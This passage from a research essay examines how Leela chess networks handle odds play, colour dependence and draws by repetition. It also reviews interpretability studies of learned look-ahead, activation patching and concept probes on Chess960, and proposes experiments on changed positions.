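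Other evidence suggests that the imitations differ from people. Kaufman (2025), in the thread on the Benjamin match, reports that 15,000 nodes worked best at knight odds against an engine that imitates grandmasters. The team chose 20,000 to be safe, but 30,000 seemed better against real players. After the increase, the knight-odds bot lost only two of nearly 1,700 games, excluding three losses on time caused by technical problems.

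The queen-odds bot also makes rare blunders. Restrepo (2025) posted a bullet game in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* in which the bot moved a bishop to c5, where a pawn on d4 could take it. This looks like an ordinary mistake, because the move would lose the bishop for a pawn even if the bot had its queen. Kaufman suspects a bug or a flaw in the particular network. Ordinary testing would not reveal an error that occurs in perhaps one game in a thousand.

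### White as the stronger side

White was always the stronger player in training, so the network learned to associate strength with colour. If Black gives the odds, the policy may suggest human-like moves for Black and predict strong engine moves for White.

Leela's developers solve this with an option called SwapColors, which exchanges the colours before passing a position to the network, so that Leela's side is always White. Chess is symmetrical except that White moves first, so the swapped position has the same best move. The network still has to play from openings in which its opponent moved first, which never happened in its training games.

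Without the swap, the network's choices for Black could be outdated in the full sense, because copying a human's move would be right for predicting the weaker side in training but wrong for a player trying to win with a piece missing. This would be unusually easy to test. Each position has an exact counterpart with the colours exchanged, so any difference in the network's move probabilities between the two must come from the colour.

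The developers say that playing Black requires the special version of the program. The way they trained the network is good evidence that it depends on colour, but they don't measure how it plays without the special version, so the size of the effect is unknown. KataGo avoids this problem by using an input for the stronger and weaker sides.

### Early draws by repetition

The odds bots often let a human repeat moves for a draw early in the game. Leela's networks receive information about repeated positions, so the cause is not an inability to detect repetition, as it is in ChessBench networks. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the handicap, so a draw looks like a good result if the opening goes badly.

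Suppose Leela's position after the opening would bring it 40% of the points against that assumed opponent. Accepting a draw, worth 50%, is correct. Against a player 300 Elo points weaker, the same position would bring about 79%:

400 × log₁₀(0.40 / 0.60) = −70, and 1 / (1 + 10^(−(300 − 70) / 400)) = 0.79

The draw now loses 0.29 points. The move that allows it was right against the opponent in training but is wrong against the current one, so it is an outdated move if the conditions include the opponent's strength.

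The Jerusalem report found that Leela's performance rating rose with the strength of its opponents, reaching 2417 against titled players. It attributes this to early draws by repetition, which weaker players supposedly accept while stronger ones play on. The results do not fit this explanation very well, since Leela drew 5 of its 17 games against titled players (29%) and 3 of the other 14 (21%). The report does not give the number of draws that were early repetitions. The weaker group may instead have included more underrated juniors, which would lower Leela's performance rating against them.

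Leela does seem to accept draws too readily, as the queen-for-knight challengers also found it fairly easy to draw by repetition while Leela was still far behind. This may come from the search as well as the network, because the developers tune settings such as the node limit against an engine that scores about 50%. More training against the same opponents would not remove the habit. The network would need the opponent's strength as an input, or the search would need to score draws lower when the opponent is weak, which Leela's draw score could do.

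### Opening theory without the knight

In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* on Lichess, ArnieChipmunk, a strong amateur who had already beaten the knight-odds bot once, notes that it follows ordinary opening theory, unlike the rook-odds and queen-odds bots. This works well in closed positions, but in sharp open games a patient human has a chance to find a winning theoretical line.

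With its b1 knight missing, Leela entered the Philidor Countergambit, an old opening that usually has a very bad reputation for Black. It captured on e5, the most tactical continuation, and Black replied with a rook sacrifice invented by Paul Morphy. White's b1 knight normally goes to c3, where it attacks the centre pawns Black relies on. With that knight missing, Black's attack was much more dangerous, and the author won after several failed attempts.

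As with the pawn move to g3 without a bishop, a known move has lost the piece supporting it. This is consistent with Kaufman's impression from the Benjamin match that opening with the e-pawn seemed to work well without the g1 knight but not so well without the b1 knight.

It is still the weakest of the three cases for an outdated preference, for several reasons:

- **The opening book.** Kaufman writes and updates a list of prepared opening moves for the bots, based partly on the network's preferences and partly on results against humans. Some of the moves that follow theory may come from that list and not from the network.
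- **The choice of opponent.** The author had published an article on this very opening and tried repeatedly to reach it. A line that loses to a specialist may still be the best choice against nearly everyone else.
- **The missing comparison.** The author does not show that capturing on e5 was White's best move with the knight on b1, or that another move was better without it.

To check the last point, a researcher could take the network's opening moves with the book turned off and score every alternative with the knight present and absent. Stockfish assumes perfect replies, so a better way to score the moves would be to play many games from each position against human-like engines and record how often White wins. The check would also need some games against people, because the July network's test results carried over to them so badly.

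## Whether the network recalculates or remembers

Comparing a network's move scores before and after a knight is removed can show that it kept an old preference, but not why. The network may work out some of a move's consequences in its single pass, and then removing the knight could change its preference. Or it may match the board to patterns that usually favoured the move, and then it could keep the preference as long as the board still resembles those patterns. Several researchers have looked for evidence of either process in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer between input and output.

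### Later moves inside the policy network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy of a 15-layer Leela transformer without search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. The researchers guessed that if the network represents later moves, it does so on the squares those moves involve.

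They started from 900,000 tactical puzzles on Lichess, taken from standard games. Each has a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. (Studies of look-ahead count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.) To find puzzles that simple rules of thumb would not solve, they removed any in which a tiny Leela network gave at least one of the player's moves more than 10% probability. They also removed any in which the large network gave one of those moves less than 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first piece has just reached, typically because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

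The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered copy in which the winning move was no longer good. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the winning move dropped sharply, the network had needed the information on that square at that layer.

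In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook gives mate on h4. In the middle layers, the network's choice of the knight move depended heavily on h4, the square the rook reaches two turns later. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect from another square averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

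Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18% or less. Other heads follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues cut the connections through which these heads pass on what the third move's piece would do from its new square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines.

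A probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from the network's activations, found the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

The patching results are stronger evidence than the probe because they show that the network's choice depends on this information. But the researchers selected difficult puzzles that the network had solved, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines.

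The altered copies are directly relevant to outdated moves, because each one changes the position slightly. A program adds or removes a pawn, or moves one piece, and keeps the result only if the network's probability for the old move falls below 10%. This filter guarantees that the network gave the old move a low probability in every copy used. Any boards where the old move had stopped working but the network still preferred it would have been discarded. Stockfish could identify those boards, which would give a count of outdated moves.

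### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines in the same network. Patching the fifth move's destination square affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle, and patching the seventh had a small effect. The probe predicted the seventh move's square only slightly better than it did from a network with random weights. The network's look-ahead is probably limited to about seven moves, which includes the player's fourth turn.

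The effect depended on the shape of the line. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then played on another square, and weakest when the player captured the piece the opponent had just moved. L12H12 mattered most in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in the rest. The same shapes had similar effects at moves 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, so the network seems to reuse a mechanism at different depths. Cruz still concludes that the evidence cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

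Cruz also looked for puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network considers both lines, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the probabilities of all moves add up to one. Damaging one line would raise the other's probability even if the network scored each line separately.

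### Right answers that the last layer overrules

A network can represent the right line and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its play was rated 1117 three layers before the end, 1670 one layer before the end and 2268 at the final layer. In some puzzles, though, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not.

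They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles with nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, then repeated the look-ahead analysis. The network still represented the solution. The third move's square had an outsized effect, and a probe could read the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68%.

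To find out why, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favoured particular features of a position, such as king safety. Using scoring terms from an old version of Stockfish, they calculated

preference for c = Σ over legal moves m of π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the move's probability at that layer and c is the score for the feature. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to safety. The researchers then pushed the activations before the final layer in a direction that reduced the weight on stopping the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

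The same push could weaken ordinary play. Training BT4 on puzzles alone had that effect, because puzzles contain far more winning sacrifices than normal games. The final layer also adds about 600 rating points overall, so the more cautious moves it leads to are usually better.

The labels were not at fault either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. These positions had probably never come up in training, so a preference that suited common positions carried over to them. These are ordinary mistakes in standard chess, but the same process could preserve an outdated move after the game changes, even if the network had correctly represented the effects of the change.

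In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value network rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy chose. A search-free player that evaluates the position after each legal move might therefore avoid many of these errors.

### Individual calculations in BT4

Lin and colleagues traced the newer BT4 network in more detail. They approximated each layer with thousands of simpler features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the squares an enemy rook defends along its rank. Researchers can switch a feature on or off to see how it affects a move. They trained these approximations on positions from standard Lichess games.

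The missed mate in one described earlier gives evidence for both recalculation and remembering. The queen can give mate on h7 because the black rook does not defend that square. When the researchers activated the rook-defence feature on h7, the mating move's probability fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, so the network was using one of the real reasons the move works. But removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%.

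In another position, BT4 found the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 that Jenner and colleagues use as an example. Features for a rook attack on h4 were active while the network was choosing the knight move, and an attention feature carried that information back to g6. This supports their finding of look-ahead with evidence from a second network, though only from selected examples.

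Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves. On average the two sets overlapped by 7%, and by only 1.6% when the network was confident. Each move seems to be supported mostly by its own features. A change to the board could therefore undermine one move without noticeably affecting how the network evaluates the other. The approximations leave out part of the network's computation, so this measure may miss some of the computation the two moves share.

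### Patterns several moves long

Memorized patterns could also explain Jenner and colleagues' results. A LessWrong post, *Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural*, argues that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. Such a pattern would include the squares that pieces need to reach later, so those squares would matter in patching experiments too. A general algorithm should work on unusual boards, while a stored pattern needs many similar examples in training.

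The post tests Leela on problems by chess composers, which differ somewhat from positions in games. The policy chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems that remained after filtering, each of which had exactly one winning move. It did better on the longer mates, although a player who calculates should find those harder. The value network gave White about a 40% chance of winning in the mates that the policy solved and 30% in those it missed. If the network had found the mates, the first figure should have been close to 100%.

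Jenner replied in the comments that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found a natural-looking first move without representing the reason for it. The original study tried to exclude such cases by filtering with a tiny network. The depth result is also hard to interpret, because composers tend to give short mates a surprising first move. The low winning chances are a better argument, but they come from the value network, which can disagree with the policy even in simple endgames.

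The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Jenner thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The post's author accepts that some look-ahead may occasionally help.

### Concept probes on Chess960

All the positions in these studies follow the standard rules, and only the composed problems were chosen partly for being unusual. Lomasov and colleagues looked inside a network on shuffled boards, but they tested whether it represented human concepts, not future moves. They used the 270M ChessBench transformer and took six concepts from 1,500 standard positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. Players rated above 2200 then labeled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept.

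They trained three kinds of probe on the standard positions and tested them on both sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on standard positions, then on Chess960 positions.

| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 → 76.5 | 77.0 → 72.5 | 63.4 → 56.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 70.4 | 65.3 → 59.2 |
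| Control of the centre | 77.2 → 72.9 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 57.2 → 51.9 |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 83.6 → 72.4 | 79.6 → 67.9 | 62.3 → 53.1 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 → 71.3 | 72.9 → 63.3 | 59.8 → 53.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 72.6 | 66.8 → 56.7 |

All 18 accuracy figures fell, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and by 7.6 on average. Lomasov and colleagues give the drop as 10–20% in their abstract, but only 4 of the drops exceed 10 points, and the largest relative to the original accuracy is about 15%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

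The drop may come from the probes. The concept vector is a list of weights v that should give a higher score to activations r⁺ from positions with the concept than to activations r⁻ from positions without it. Training minimises

λ · Σ|v| + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺)

The first term keeps most of the weights near zero, so the probe uses few activations. In standard chess, knight outposts may often occur alongside a castled king or a particular pawn structure. A probe that detects the pawn structure instead of the outposts would do well on standard positions and fail on shuffled ones, even if the network still represented outposts elsewhere in its activations.

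One possible solution is to train the probe on Chess960 positions, which Lomasov and colleagues tried. Their logistic regression probes did worse on all six concepts than those trained on standard positions. They suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that 40 examples of a concept are too few to train a probe on 1,024 activations. With 40 examples, a single position also shifts the detection rate by 2.5 percentage points.

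Other results in the same study cast doubt on using probe accuracy to judge how well the network plays. By layer 15 of 18, probe accuracy had fallen to between 50% and 65% for most concepts, even on standard positions, where the network plays well. Strong play evidently doesn't require these concepts to be in a form that a simple probe can detect. Lomasov and colleagues also describe the network's Chess960 play as a collapse, although Schultz and colleagues measured only a moderate loss for the same network.

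### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run the look-ahead analysis on positions where a piece, a rule or the goal has changed. Cruz names unfamiliar positions and modified rules as future work. Such a test would also need the change to appear in the network's input. An antichess game starts from the same input as a standard one, so any line Leela represented there would be a line of standard chess.

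A missing piece is the easiest case to test. A researcher could take puzzles that Leela solves, remove or move a piece so that the winning line fails, and use Stockfish to find the new best line. Patching Leela's activations would then show whether its first move depends on the later squares of the old line or the new one.

| Later squares that affect the choice | Move played | Likely explanation |
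|---|---|---|
| New line | New best move | The network recalculated |
| New line | Old move | It recalculated, but a learned preference overruled the result |
| Old line | Old move | It kept the old pattern |
| Neither | Either, or another move | The board is too unfamiliar, or the network is not looking ahead |

The researcher should use Stockfish to select the altered boards, because selecting those where the network changes its move would decide the result in advance. The researcher would also need boards where a similar change leaves the old line intact. A probe trained on standard puzzles could fail for the same reasons as the concept probes, so the conclusions should rest mainly on patching. If the old line persisted, the outdated move could still be either a means pursued as an end or a plain prediction error.

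The method requires positions with a single forced line. Few of the Chess960 starting positions that Mészáros and colleagues used have one, so tactical positions from later in Chess960 games would be better.

Castling is a natural choice for testing a changed rule because the network's input includes castling rights. The researcher could take puzzles in which the winning line involves castling and clear those rights. Testing other rules or goals would need a network that takes them as input, or some retraining. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) offers a hint that an input can redirect the computation. As the Elo setting rises, the attention layers that matter for finding knight forks lie deeper, although the weights stay the same. However, that setting changes only the level of play, not the rules or the goal.

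To test a changed goal, the LessWrong post's author suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead mechanism should adapt faster than a collection of patterns for ordinary play. Jenner expected fine-tuning to beat training from scratch, but mostly because of skills closer to pattern recognition, so learning speed alone would not show whether the network looks ahead. Patching the network before and after fine-tuning could show whether it has learned to represent the cooperative reply. The post's author had removed problems with invented rules from the original collection, and some of those might also be useful tests.

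Short tactics are the place to start testing for recalculation, because the evidence for look-ahead extends only to about seven moves. Without the bishop, g3 leaves weak squares that usually matter much later, so a network that recalculated perfectly within its range could still play g3.
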